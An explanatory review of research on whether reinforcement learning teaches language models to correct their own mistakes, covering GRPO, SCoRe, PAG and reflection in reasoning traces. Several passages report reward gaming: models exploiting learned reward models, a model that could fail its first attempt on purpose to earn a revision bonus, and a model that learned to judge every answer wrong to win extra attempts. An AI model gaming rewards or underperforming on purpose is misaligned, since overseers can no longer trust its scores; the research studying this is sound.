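# Can reinforcement learning let a language model correct its own failures, and how far do the gains carry?

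## What does it mean for a model to correct its own failures?

A language model is a program that writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. It picks each token according to probabilities that it computes from the text so far and its weights. The weights are numbers, often many billions of them, that are learned in training and normally stay fixed while the model is in use. Reinforcement learning (RL) is training by trial and error. The model attempts a task, a check scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make attempts like the successful ones more probable. Developers widely use RL to improve models at mathematics and programming. Because many of the attempts fail, people often describe RL as letting a model learn from its mistakes.

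The phrase "correct its own failures" covers different abilities, and a model can have one without the others. Suppose a user asks for a function that averages a list of exam scores. The model writes code that divides the sum of the scores by the number of scores. Then someone passes in an empty list, and the program divides by zero and crashes.

The user can paste the error message into the conversation, and the model can reply with a version that checks for an empty list first. This is revision within a session. The correction exists only in the text of the conversation. The model's weights don't change, so the fix doesn't remain in the model after the session ends. When the error message is included, the model has a reported fault to repair. If the user only writes "check your answer", the model has to find the fault first, or recognise that there is none. Revision with no outside information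 on whether the answer was wrong is called intrinsic self-correction.

The developer could have set the same task during training, run the model's program on test lists that included an empty one, and scored the crash as a failure. This time, the training would change the model's weights. After enough such training, the model may write the check for an empty list in its first draft, possibly without getting any better at revising.

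Many users also expect a model that has fixed a mistake to avoid it in later conversations. Even a model that repairs every crash users report may not do this. Suppose a model writes a program on Monday that crashes because of an unguarded division, and repairs it after seeing the error message. On Tuesday, a colleague asks for a function that averages delivery times. A human programmer would probably remember the mistake, but a deployed model may well repeat it because its weights stay fixed after release. The exception is if someone saved a note about Monday's crash and put it into the new conversation.

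### From imitation to trial and error

The simplest way to prevent the crash is to show the model a good program. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trainers collect example answers and the algorithm raises the probability of each token in them. This works, but DeepSeek-AI (2025) argued in *DeepSeek-R1* that imitating human reasoning limits a model to the level of the people who wrote the examples and keeps it from finding better reasoning that no person would have written down. SFT on good examples also doesn't train the model on its own errors, such as the crashing program.

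RL includes the model's own errors in its training data. The training loop in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) starts with a batch of problems, and the current model writes several answers to each. Every answer is scored, and the scores determine how much to raise or lower each answer's probability. The weights are then updated, and the loop repeats with the updated model. The base model is the model before this loop begins, even if it has already been through SFT.

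This kind of training is on-policy, meaning that the model learns from outputs it has just produced rather than from answers written by a person or an older version of the model. *DeepSeekMath* includes a test of whether using fresh outputs matters, on a small model with 1.3 billion weights. One run trained on correct answers written by the starting model, while another kept drawing new answers from the model as it changed. The two runs performed about equally early on, when the model still resembled its starting point, but the run with fresh answers did clearly better later.

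RL needs a way to score the model's attempts. In RL from human feedback, a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answers people will prefer. *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for training language models, replaced that network with a checking function and named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). An attempt earned 10 points if it passed the check and none otherwise. For mathematics, the function can compare the model's answer with an answer key. For code, *DeepSeek-R1* describes running the model's programs against test cases. Its developers didn't use learned reward models at this stage because they had seen language models learn to exploit them during long RL runs, raising the score without improving the answers. Their model R1-Zero, which had no SFT before RL, went from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition.

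The check determines what the model can learn, and it may miss failures. A test suite that never tries an empty list would give full marks to a program that crashes on one. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) also point out in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that a reward for the outcome arrives only at the last token, which makes it hard to tell which earlier step deserves the credit or blame.

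### How GRPO turns eight attempts into an update

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, is a common algorithm for the update step. An older algorithm, PPO, needs a second network of about the model's own size to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and compares several attempts at the same problem with one another. Each attempt gets a number called its advantage:

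advantage = (reward of the attempt − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Say the model writes eight versions of the averaging function and two pass every test. A pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0.

- The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25.
- The variance is (2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²) / 8 = 0.1875, and the standard deviation is its square root, 0.433.
- Each passing program gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73.
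- Each failing program gets −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58.

The algorithm applies an attempt's advantage to every token in it. This looks crude, since a failing program with ten sound lines and one bad division gets a downward push on all eleven. But the sound lines probably occur in the passing programs too, where they get an upward push, and the two sides balance exactly (2 × 1.73 and 6 × 0.58 both come to about 3.46). Roughly speaking, what survives is whatever distinguishes the passing programs from the failing ones, which here ought to be the check for an empty list. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved a precise version for right-or-wrong rewards: the update from one problem equals the average difference between the right and the wrong attempts, multiplied by the group's standard deviation. (Their result leaves aside two brakes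 in the full algorithm, one that limits how much a single step can exploit a change in a token's probability and one that penalises drift from a reference copy of the model.)

Under plain GRPO, the model learns from a failed attempt only if another attempt at the same problem succeeded. If all eight programs crash, every reward is zero and equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero.) The advantages are also zero if all eight programs pass.

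Unanimous groups are common. Bay and Yearick used the published success rates of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on 215,608 mathematics problems to calculate that about 44% of the problems would give no signal in groups of eight. A larger group helps with problems that the model occasionally solves, but not with the 4% of problems that it failed in all 64 recorded attempts, if its true success rate on them is zero. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards unanimous groups and samples others, which avoids wasted updates but cannot produce a success that the model would never sample.

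A right answer can also be luck. With eight attempts at a four-option question, blind guessing yields two right answers on average, and those two would get the same +1.73 as two careful solutions. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, call this a spurious advantage. It grows when success is rare, so one right attempt among sixteen gets about +3.87, however it came about. It is less clear how much harm this does. On a very small model, with half a billion weights, Wang and colleagues replaced the formula with one that gives every right attempt the same credit, and the average over eight mathematics benchmarks rose modestly, from 34.2 to 36.6.

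### Measuring success

Since a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, researchers often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model solves a problem on 2% of attempts, its pass@1 on that problem is 2% and its pass@64 is 1 − 0.98⁶⁴, or about 73%. The problem would still be poorly suited to GRPO with groups of eight, because all eight attempts would fail about 85% of the time.

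The true success rate p is unknown in practice, and putting a measured rate into the formula gives an answer that is too low on average, as *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) explains. The usual remedy is to draw n attempts, with n larger than k, count the c correct ones, and compute the share of all possible sets of k attempts that contain at least one success: 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

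Comparing pass@1 with pass@64 helps show what training changed. If pass@1 rises while pass@64 stays the same, the model is producing correct answers more often on problems it could already solve within 64 attempts, and there is little evidence that it can solve new ones. A high pass@64 alone is weak evidence of self-correction, because it only shows that the 64 attempts included a correct answer, which someone or something still has to identify.

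It also matters which tasks a score comes from. Held-in tasks or environments are of the kind used in training, and held-out ones are of a kind excluded from it. Transfer is the change in performance on held-out tasks caused by training on other tasks, and it can be negative. "Held-out" is ambiguous, because a new shopping task on a familiar website and a laboratory simulation may both be new to a model that trained on shopping. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) distinguish unseen tasks in a familiar environment from unseen environments, and say that much of the published evidence that RL generalises concerns the first, easier case. In their preliminary runs, scores rose in the training environment but fell in unseen ones.

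### The hopes of 2023

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), the best-known early work on self-correction, involved no training. One model wrote a draft, wrote feedback on it, and used the feedback to rewrite it, for up to four rounds. Scores rose by about 20 percentage points on average over seven tasks. The gains were largest where quality was a matter of preference, as in dialogue replies, where GPT-4's score went from 25.4 to 74.6. In mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong, the three main models gained between 0 and 0.2 points. ChatGPT's feedback on its answers was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. When an outside source indicated which answers were wrong, the gain grew to more than 5 points, so the models could repair some of their errors but mostly failed to notice them.

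*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) carried corrections from one attempt to the next. After a failure, the model wrote a short reflection on what had gone wrong, and the system added it to the prompt for the next attempt. This method scored 91% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, where the best earlier result was GPT-4's 80%. It resembles lasting learning more than *Self-Refine* does, but the model's weights never changed, and the memory usually held no more than three reflections. In the averaging example, the model would write a note about empty lists and read it before its next attempt at the same function.

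Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) then found, in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, that the reported gains on reasoning tasks often depended on the answer key. Earlier experiments, including one in *Reflexion*, had used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising, so the model never changed a right answer and its score could hardly fall. With this help, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 95.5% to 97.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer, accuracy fell to 91.5% after one round of review and 89.0% after two.

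The size of that 6.5-point fall is uncertain, because GPT-4 was tested on only 200 of the questions and the difference is thirteen answers. GPT-3.5, tested on all 1,319, fell only from 75.9% to 74.7%. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, however, it fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after a single review, apparently because the request to look for problems made it more likely to choose another plausible option. The direction of the change is more certain than its size, since none of the four models scored higher after review than with its first answers on any of the benchmarks, and rewording the request did not help.

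Huang and colleagues also found that some gains came from a weak first prompt. One *Self-Refine* task asked for a sentence containing a long list of given concepts, and revision raised the score from 44.0 to 67.0. When Huang and colleagues put the fuller instructions into the first prompt, the model scored 81.8 before any revision, and revision then lowered the score to 75.1.

These results come from 2023 models and don't set limits on the systems of late 2026. The paper's diagnosis, that models could often write a better answer but could not reliably tell whether one was needed, has held up better than its title. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a 2024 survey, concluded that self-correction works where reliable outside feedback is available, and that large-scale fine-tuning can also produce it. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*,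 Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) used RL to train a model specifically for the second attempt.

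## Can reinforcement learning teach a model to fix a wrong answer?

Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind released SCoRe (Self-Correction via Reinforcement Learning) in September 2024 and presented it in 2025 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. It was the first clear success at intrinsic self-correction. After training, the model's second answers were better than its first, without it being told which of the first were wrong.

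The model answers a problem, reads an instruction that begins "There might be an error in the solution above", and answers again. The instruction is the same for right and wrong answers, so it doesn't reveal whether the first attempt was correct. Before training, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 Google model, solved 52.6% of 500 competition problems from the MATH benchmark on its first attempt but only 41.4% on its second. Correcting wrong answers added 4.6 points, but changing right answers to wrong ones subtracted 15.8. *Multi-Layer GRPO* (2025) reports similar results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model. When prompted to correct itself, that model spoiled at least twice as many answers as it fixed on each of four mathematics benchmarks.

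### Why examples of good corrections were not enough

The obvious remedy is SFT on examples of successful revision. Kumar and colleagues had Gemini write many two-attempt transcripts and built training data from them in two ways. The first, based on an older method called STaR, kept only the transcripts in which a wrong answer became right. The second, Pair-SFT, paired a wrong answer with a right answer to the same problem, as if the second were a revision of the first. They also tried both methods with extra examples in which a right answer stayed right.

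| Training (MATH, % of problems) | First attempt | Second attempt | Repaired | Spoiled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| STaR | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| STaR with right-to-right examples | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Pair-SFT with right-to-right examples | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |

STaR's examples all began with a wrong answer, so the model learned how to change an answer but not when to keep one, and it turned even more right answers into wrong ones than before. The extra examples fixed that but also halved the number of wrong answers it corrected. When they were added to Pair-SFT, none of the 500 answers went from wrong to right or from right to wrong. Kumar and colleagues call this "behaviour collapse", in which the model gives the best first answer it can and then repeats it with small edits or none.

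SFT also suffered from distribution shift, a mismatch between the mistakes in the training data and the trained model's own mistakes. During Pair-SFT, the model got better at fixing a set of answers from the starting model but worse at fixing answers it had just written itself. The problem was clearer in the programming results. After Pair-SFT, Gemini 1.0 Pro could fix 59.8% of the faulty programs written by another model, PaLM 2, up from 47.3%. But when the trained model revised its own programs, its score fell from 56.1% to 54.3%.

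*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) tested whether better-chosen examples, which imitate the model's own mistakes more carefully, would work. It used three very small models, with 1 to 1.5 billion weights. The idea comes from self-driving research, where engineers shift a car's camera at random and train the system to steer back into its lane. For multiplication of four-digit numbers and for 4×4 Sudoku, the researchers planted errors in a fifth of the worked solutions. Each error consisted of a wrong step, the words "Ah! I made a mistake", and the correct step. The training ignored the wrong step itself, so that the models would learn to recognise and repair errors without learning to make them.

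The planted errors were realistic. For each model, Wu and colleagues collected 100 multiplication solutions with real errors, made by a copy of the model trained only on clean solutions. The generator that produced the planted errors reproduced over 95% of these real errors exactly at least once in 10,000 tries. Even so, the models' skill at correcting planted errors hardly carried over to real ones. When a Sudoku solution was cut off just after an error, the Qwen model flagged 94% of planted errors but only 8% of real ones. On multiplication, the Gemma model flagged 83% of planted errors and 20% of real ones. Qwen did best on multiplication, where it flagged 78% of real errors but repaired only 40%, compared with 99% of planted errors. In a quarter of the failed repairs, it flagged a mistake and then repeated the same wrong step.

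A likely reason is that a model's real errors are steps its weights rate as probable, and it uses the same weights to check them. This makes them harder for the model to detect than a digit altered at random. Wu and colleagues conclude that this helps explain why on-policy RL works, but they compared two kinds of supervised training, not supervised training with RL. The claim about RL therefore still depends on results like SCoRe's.

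### Why plain RL also stops revising

On-policy RL removes the mismatch, because the model practises on mistakes it has just made, but this doesn't prevent the collapse. Kumar and colleagues first tried a simple reward of 1 if the second answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Both the first and second answers became more accurate during training, but the gap between them did not widen, and the model soon stopped changing its answers.

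A reward based only on the final answer doesn't distinguish between correcting a mistake and repeating a correct first answer. Suppose a training problem has the answer 3. A model that first writes 1 and then corrects it to 3 gets the same reward as a model that writes 3 and copies it. Training can therefore raise the reward either by teaching revision or by improving first answers, and improving first answers doesn't require the model to learn to find errors. On new problems, some first answers will be wrong, and a model that has learned to copy will repeat them. A model that rarely changes its answer also rarely produces a successful revision for the algorithm to reinforce, so training does little to make it revise more often.

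### How SCoRe makes revision pay

SCoRe has two stages, and the first closes off the easy route. Write r₁ and r₂ for the correctness of the two attempts, each 1 or 0. Stage I maximises, on average over problems,

r₂ − β₂ × KL(first attempt of the current model ‖ first attempt of the base model)

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. It is zero if the current model would write first attempts exactly as the base model did. The penalty therefore keeps the first attempts, including their mistakes, close to the base model's, so the model can increase its reward only by changing its second attempts. The penalty's weight, β₂, was 0.1 for mathematics and 0.25 for code. A much weaker penalty, with a weight of 0.01, applies to both attempts in both stages, as is usual in RL for language models.

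Stage II drops the strong penalty and rewards both attempts for being right. The second attempt also earns a bonus:

α × (r₂ − r₁)

With α = 2, the four possible transitions give these rewards for the second attempt:

| First attempt | Second attempt | r₂ | Bonus | Reward for the second attempt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| wrong | wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| wrong | right | 1 | +2 | 3 |
| right | right | 1 | 0 | 1 |
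| right | wrong | 0 | −2 | −2 |

Plain RL would score the four rows 0, 1, 1 and 0, giving a repair the same score as a copied right answer. With the bonus, the repair scores three times as much and a spoiled answer scores below zero. The formula equals (1 + α) × r₂ − α × r₁. Since r₁ is fixed once the model has given its first answer, a right second answer scores 3 more than a wrong one, compared with 1 more under plain RL. The actual runs used α = 10, which makes the difference 11.

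If a model were trained on the sum of the rewards for both attempts, it might learn to fail on purpose the first time. In the table's example, a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 0 + 3 = 3, while two right answers earn 1 + 1 = 2. SCoRe avoids this by crediting each attempt only with its own reward, so the bonus changes the probability of the tokens in the second answer but not of those in the first. However, Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), who trained models with a different reward for corrected answers in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, mention that they have seen the exploit in their own code.

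### Where the gains came from

On MATH, the accuracy of the second attempt is the accuracy of the first, plus repairs, minus spoiled answers:

- Base model: 52.6 + 4.6 − 15.8 = 41.4
- SCoRe: 60.0 + 5.8 − 1.4 = 64.4

The effect of revising went from −11.2 points to +4.4, an improvement of 15.6, which is the figure that Kumar and colleagues put in their abstract. Of that, 14.4 points come from no longer spoiling right answers and 1.2 from more repairs. In numbers of problems, spoiled answers fell from 79 to 7, while repairs rose from 23 to 29. (The repairs look slightly better as a share of the wrong first answers, of which there were fewer after training. That share rose from about 10% to 14.5%.)

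A model that always repeated its first answer would have a revision effect of zero, so it would get 11.2 of the 15.6 points without correcting anything. SCoRe's revision effect of +4.4 is therefore the better measure of what it achieved. That is a real gain, and no earlier method in the comparison exceeded +1.8.

In programming, by contrast, most of the improvement came from fixing wrong answers. Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on one set of short programming tasks, MBPP, and tested it on another, HumanEval, which has 164 problems. Accuracy on first attempts did not improve (53.7% before training, 52.4% after), but accuracy on second attempts rose from 56.7% to 64.6%. The number of wrong programs the model fixed on its second attempt rose from 13 to 25, while the number of correct programs it spoiled fell from 8 to 5. The base model had spoiled few programs, so there was less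 to gain from preventing that. The sample inputs and outputs that usually come with HumanEval problems may also have helped, because a model can trace them through its code, whereas a competition problem offers no such check.

Several runs with one ingredient missing show what each part contributed on MATH:

| Version | First attempt | Second attempt | Effect of revising |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
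| Full SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | +4.4 |
| RL on a single attempt only | 61.8 | 59.4 | −2.4 |
| Without Stage I | 59.2 | 61.4 | +2.2 |
| Without the bonus | 60.0 | 62.6 | +2.6 |
| STaR in place of RL in Stage II | 56.2 | 58.4 | +2.2 |

Both Stage I and the bonus seem to help, though each comparison rests on a difference of about ten problems out of 500. Single-attempt RL gave the best first answers in the table but did not teach the model to revise them, since accuracy still fell on the second attempt.

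That row is also the fairest baseline for SCoRe. Ordinary RL without revision scores 61.8%, so SCoRe's second attempt scores 2.6 points higher but takes roughly twice the computation. Kumar and colleagues also tested using the extra computation to sample more answers and take a majority vote. With a total of 32 answers per problem, voting over 32 independent attempts raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while voting over 16 attempts that had each been revised once raised it by 10.5.

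### Does SCoRe work on other models?

DeepMind did not release its code, and attempts to rebuild SCoRe on small open models have had more modest results. *PAG* (Jiang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) compared SCoRe with single-attempt RL, plain two-attempt RL, which is expected to collapse, and its own method. The table gives the final accuracy after any revision.

| Small open model (test) | RL on one attempt | Plain RL on two | SCoRe | PAG |
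| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B (MATH) | 62.4 | 64.0 | 63.9 | 65.2 |
| Llama3-8B (MATH) | 32.4 | 35.4 | 35.2 | 36.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (average of four mathematics tests) | 35.5 | 36.9 | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The 1.5-billion-parameter model did collapse under plain two-attempt RL, soon changing its answer only rarely, and SCoRe slowed this down. But the collapse barely reduced final accuracy, and SCoRe's two stages added at most half a point. This weakens the case for SCoRe's particular design more than the case for training on two attempts, which beat single-attempt RL on all three models.

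PAG addresses a weakness that Huang and colleagues had found, that models can't tell whether an answer needs revising. The model answers, judges its own answer, and tries again only if it judged the answer wrong. During training, an answer key is used to score both the answers and the judgements. After this training, the 1.5-billion-weight model judged its answers correctly 81.7% of the time, though it still missed about a third of its wrong answers. The same model trained with SCoRe judged correctly only 8.2% of the time. That is so far below chance that it had probably stopped giving usable verdicts when asked, so its restraint in revising did not come with an ability to judge which answers were right.

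When Jiang and colleagues credited the model's judgement of an answer with rewards from the next attempt, the model learned to judge every answer wrong, because doing so always gave it another chance to earn reward.

There is more evidence that SCoRe's restraint is narrow. Abbasloo and Cheng, at Microsoft Research, rebuilt SCoRe on Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B and then had other models argue against the answers. Strictly speaking this is no longer intrinsic self-correction, since the model receives an outside opinion, but the opinion may be wrong. SCoRe improved the first answers on both models, by 2 points and 6 points on average over nine benchmarks. It did nothing for the model's steadiness. When Gemini-3.8-flash argued against a right answer of Qwen3-8B, the untrained model kept the answer 31% of the time and the SCoRe model 27%. Both gave way almost always when the challenger was right, but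 that is little credit to them, as they gave way most of the time anyway. (The SCoRe run was short, with 250 updates against 3,000 in DeepMind's mathematics run, so a longer one might have done better.)

Abbasloo and Cheng got much better results by training a model directly on disagreement. The model writes an answer, argues against it in a separate context without seeing the answer key, decides whether the objection is correct, and gives a final answer. It has to object to right answers as well as wrong ones, so always keeping the first answer is not a safe policy, and neither is always accepting the objection. The reward covers the first answer, the decision about the objection, and the final answer, with equal penalties for abandoning a right answer and for rejecting a correct objection. In the same test against Gemini-3.8-flash, this model kept 78% of its right answers. It accepted 73%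 of correct objections, compared with 97% for the untrained model, but its average across the two rates was 12 points higher.

### What the model must be able to do beforehand

RL needs some successful repairs to reinforce, and a model may produce hardly any. In *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked Llama3.1-8B to revise wrong solutions to mathematics problems, and it reached the right answer 68% of the time in English and 35% in Korean. They then ran ordinary GRPO on this model and two others of similar size, which raised accuracy on Korean problems by only 0.2 to 3.4 points. They also gave each trained model 100 wrong solutions from each of two Korean test sets, and it corrected between 2% and 29% of them.

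Next, before the RL, Kim and colleagues switched off individual neurons in each network to find the ones that matter most for handling Korean, then fine-tuned about 100 of them in the early layers, a tiny part of the network. The same RL now added 2.7 to 8.7 points, and the models corrected 53% to 71% of the wrong solutions in five of the six tests. In the other test, Qwen3-8B stayed at 4% on the school mathematics problems. They think the models could already reason and revise in English, and that the tuning let them use this ability on Korean input.

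That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The models were tuned on worked solutions that contain a mistake and its correction, and that move from English through a mixture of languages to Korean. They had therefore practised both self-correction and Korean before the second round of RL. The RL also rewarded single answers and never revision, so the poor first result is less surprising given SCoRe's ablations. The study shows that ordinary RL did not create the habit of revising in a language where the model was weak. It remains unknown whether a reward aimed at revision would have.

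Training on individual steps gives some support to the idea that ability has to come first. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) describes a method for models of 7 to 14 billion weights. The method uses preference pairs, raising the probability of one continuation relative to another. It is not on-policy RL, because it trains on a fixed data set instead of fresh attempts. The first stage teaches the model to prefer a correct next step to an incorrect one. The second stage starts from text that already contains a wrong step and teaches the model to prefer flagging and fixing it to carrying on.

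When the researchers skipped the first stage, Qwen2-7B scored 53.1% on MATH, slightly below its 53.9% before training. With both stages it reached 55.6%. Across seven models, the full method added only 1.1 points on MATH and 0.7 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Preference training on single steps, without practice in correcting errors, added 0.9 and 0.3. The correction practice therefore added 0.2 points on MATH and 0.4 on GSM8K, although the difference was larger on an undergraduate science test.

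The same work shows that the share of errors a method catches is not enough to measure self-correction. On Llama-3.1-8B, two earlier methods flagged 50% and 55% of the wrong steps in the model's solutions, while the new one flagged only 33%. Yet the earlier methods scored 48.5% and 48.7% on MATH, below the untrained model's 50.4%, and the new one scored 51.0%. A method can catch more errors and still score lower if it also raises false alarms or repairs errors badly, as Gemini did before SCoRe.

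### More than one round

Kumar and colleagues trained their model for a single round of revision because their infrastructure did not allow more. When they let the trained model make up to ten successive attempts at each MATH problem, its accuracy rose slightly after the second attempt and then levelled off. They suspect that repeated revision soon produces text unlike any the model saw in training.

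Training on more attempts per problem helps somewhat. When Jiang and colleagues trained their 1.5-billion-parameter model on up to four attempts instead of two, its accuracy after eight attempts rose by 1 point. Training on three raised it by 0.3 points. Most of the improvement still came between the first answer and the second. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) reports the same pattern for Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B over three rounds. The first correction accounted for most of the gain, and later rounds added nothing when the system accepted only revisions that raised an internal score.

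A model may not need practice in long sequences of revisions. In *Harness Learning Enables Generalizable Test-Time Adaptation* (2026), a model learns to revise a harness, the program that surrounds another model and organises its work. Training on successive revisions did not consistently beat training on single ones, and models trained only on single revisions still improved their harnesses over several rounds.

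RL also sharply increased repairs in image generation. *Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a model that can both generate and inspect images to compare its picture with the request and edit it, for up to three rounds. The model repaired 20.6% of its failed pictures after SFT on such sequences and 64.9% after RL. Accuracy rose by 11 points over the three rounds, with 9 of those points gained in the first round. Checking a picture against a short description is probably easier than checking a proof, which would fit the view that detecting the error is the hard part of self-correction.

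More rounds also give a model more chances to change a right answer to a wrong one. In a three-round version of their test, in which the model argued against its own answers, Abbasloo and Cheng measured the share of questions that a model got right in every round. It was 50% for untrained Qwen3-8B, 53% for the SCoRe version, and 70% for the version trained on disagreement.

Much stronger systems can still break what already works when they revise, even with outside help. *LongCLI-Bench* (2026) gave leading coding agents of early 2026 long programming tasks and feedback after each of three rounds. The agents met more of the new requirements each round, with smaller gains in the last. But on tests of whether existing features still worked, pass rates fell between the second and third rounds for Claude Opus 4.6 (95% to 90%) and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (85% to 80%), while rising for GPT-5.3-Codex (95%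 to 100%).

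## Do reasoning models catch their mistakes as they think?

SCoRe trained a model to revise its answer after an instruction that mentioned a possible error. Reasoning models seem to check themselves without that instruction. Before answering, they write out their working in a long reasoning trace, which often includes phrases such as "wait" and "let me check". If these checks catch real mistakes, then ordinary RL on final answers already teaches self-correction, and special rewards for revision are less necessary.

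### The "aha moment"

Much of the belief that models learn to check their own work without being taught comes from *DeepSeek-R1*, released in January 2025. The paper's R1-Zero model was rewarded only for correct final answers and for following the required format, not for checking its work. Its reasoning traces still grew longer during training, and at one point it suddenly began using the word "wait" more often. In the best-known example, an intermediate version of the model was partway through an equation with nested square roots when it wrote "That's an aha moment I can flag here" and began to go over its steps again. DeepSeek's researchers took this as a sign that a model with the right incentives will develop advanced strategies without being taught them.

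The example itself is weak evidence. The model squares both sides of the equation, just as it had the first time, and the published excerpt ends before showing whether there was a mistake to find. (After peer review at *Nature*, the team toned down its human-like descriptions of the model, as Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reported.)

RL probably did not create the behaviour either. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) describes a test on 500 MATH problems in which DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which R1-Zero was trained, already wrote "Aha" and "wait" before any RL. R1-Zero reflected more often, but more reflection did not necessarily mean higher accuracy. *Logic-RL* (2025) describes a replication in which words such as "check" and "verify" gradually became more common.

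In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) traced the word "wait" through the training of many open models. They examined 18 RL runs on base models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights that hardly ever used the word. Accuracy on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, rose by a median of 42.9 points, yet in 17 of the runs "wait" still appeared less than once per 20,000 tokens. Phrases like "hold on" did not take its place. But 13 of 14 models picked up the word from SFT on reasoning traces.

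RL can strengthen or remove an existing habit, depending on the training recipe. In OLMo-3, an open model released with its intermediate versions, RL raised the rate of "wait" from 4.9 to 12.4 per thousand tokens. Kou and colleagues also taught a small model to write "wait" 7.5 times per thousand tokens, then trained it with GRPO. The model stopped using the word, while its accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%. These counts don't measure self-correction, since a model can recheck its work without writing "wait". But they show that RL can produce large gains without the word, and that its presence is weak evidence of what RL taught.

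### What happens after the first answer

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined whether reflection changes answers. They studied eight open reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion weights. Four had been trained with RL, and four by distillation, which means learning to imitate other models' traces. Each model produced 3,427 solutions to problems from five mathematics sets. More than half of the solutions were to the 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, which each model attempted 32 times.

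In a reasoning trace, a model often gives an answer, keeps reasoning, and gives an answer again. Kang and colleagues had another language model read each trace and mark every line that gave an answer to the problem, or a value one trivial step away from it. People checked 426 of the marked answers and accepted 94%. A separate program compared the answers with the answer key to judge whether they were right. The researchers counted everything after the first marked answer as reflection.

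Over 90% of reflections confirmed the previous answer, whether it was right or wrong. For most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

The 90% figure makes reflection look worse than it is, because a good check should confirm right answers. The last column below gives a more informative measure, the rise in accuracy divided by the share of first answers that were wrong.

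| Model | First answer right (%) | Final answer right (%) | Net gain as a share of wrong first answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 62.3 | 65.1 | 7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.5 | 64.4 | 8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 79.8 | 81.4 | 8% |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 78.8 | 81.2 | 11% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 89.1 | 90.6 | 14% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 79.3 | 82.4 | 15% |
| Magistral-Small-2506 | 82.0 | 85.0 | 17% |
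| Qwen3-8B | 81.2 | 84.7 | 19% |

Even the best of these models corrected less than a fifth of its wrong first answers, after subtracting the right ones it changed to wrong. The models also checked their answers most on the easiest problems. Qwen3-8B stated an answer almost seven times per trace on MATH-500, where it was usually right, but fewer than four times on AIME 2025. The checks still helped somewhat. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first answer, its accuracy fell by 3.8 points, though it used 30% fewer tokens.

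### What reflective examples teach

Training on reflective traces helps a lot, even though reflection changes few answers. To find out why, Kang and colleagues took correct traces that stated the right answer more than six times and cut them off after the first, second or later statement, up to the sixth. They fine-tuned two small models, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on the resulting data sets. Every set contained 28 million tokens, so the one with the longest traces covered about half as many problems as the one with the shortest.

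The longest traces nevertheless gave the highest accuracy, 4.05 points above the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points, and changes after the first answer for only 0.3. Kang and colleagues suggest that the extra passages show a model several ways to solve the same problem. That is plausible, but they did not test it directly.

These traces mostly repeated an answer that was already right, so they gave the models little practice in correcting mistakes. For a second experiment, the researchers collected two traces for each of about 6,000 problems, one in which a wrong answer became right and one in which every stated answer was right. They then varied the share of corrective traces in the training data from 0% to 100%. The chance that a right answer would follow a wrong one showed no upward trend, staying between 5.0% and 5.9% for Llama and between 3.6% and 4.6%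 for Qwen.

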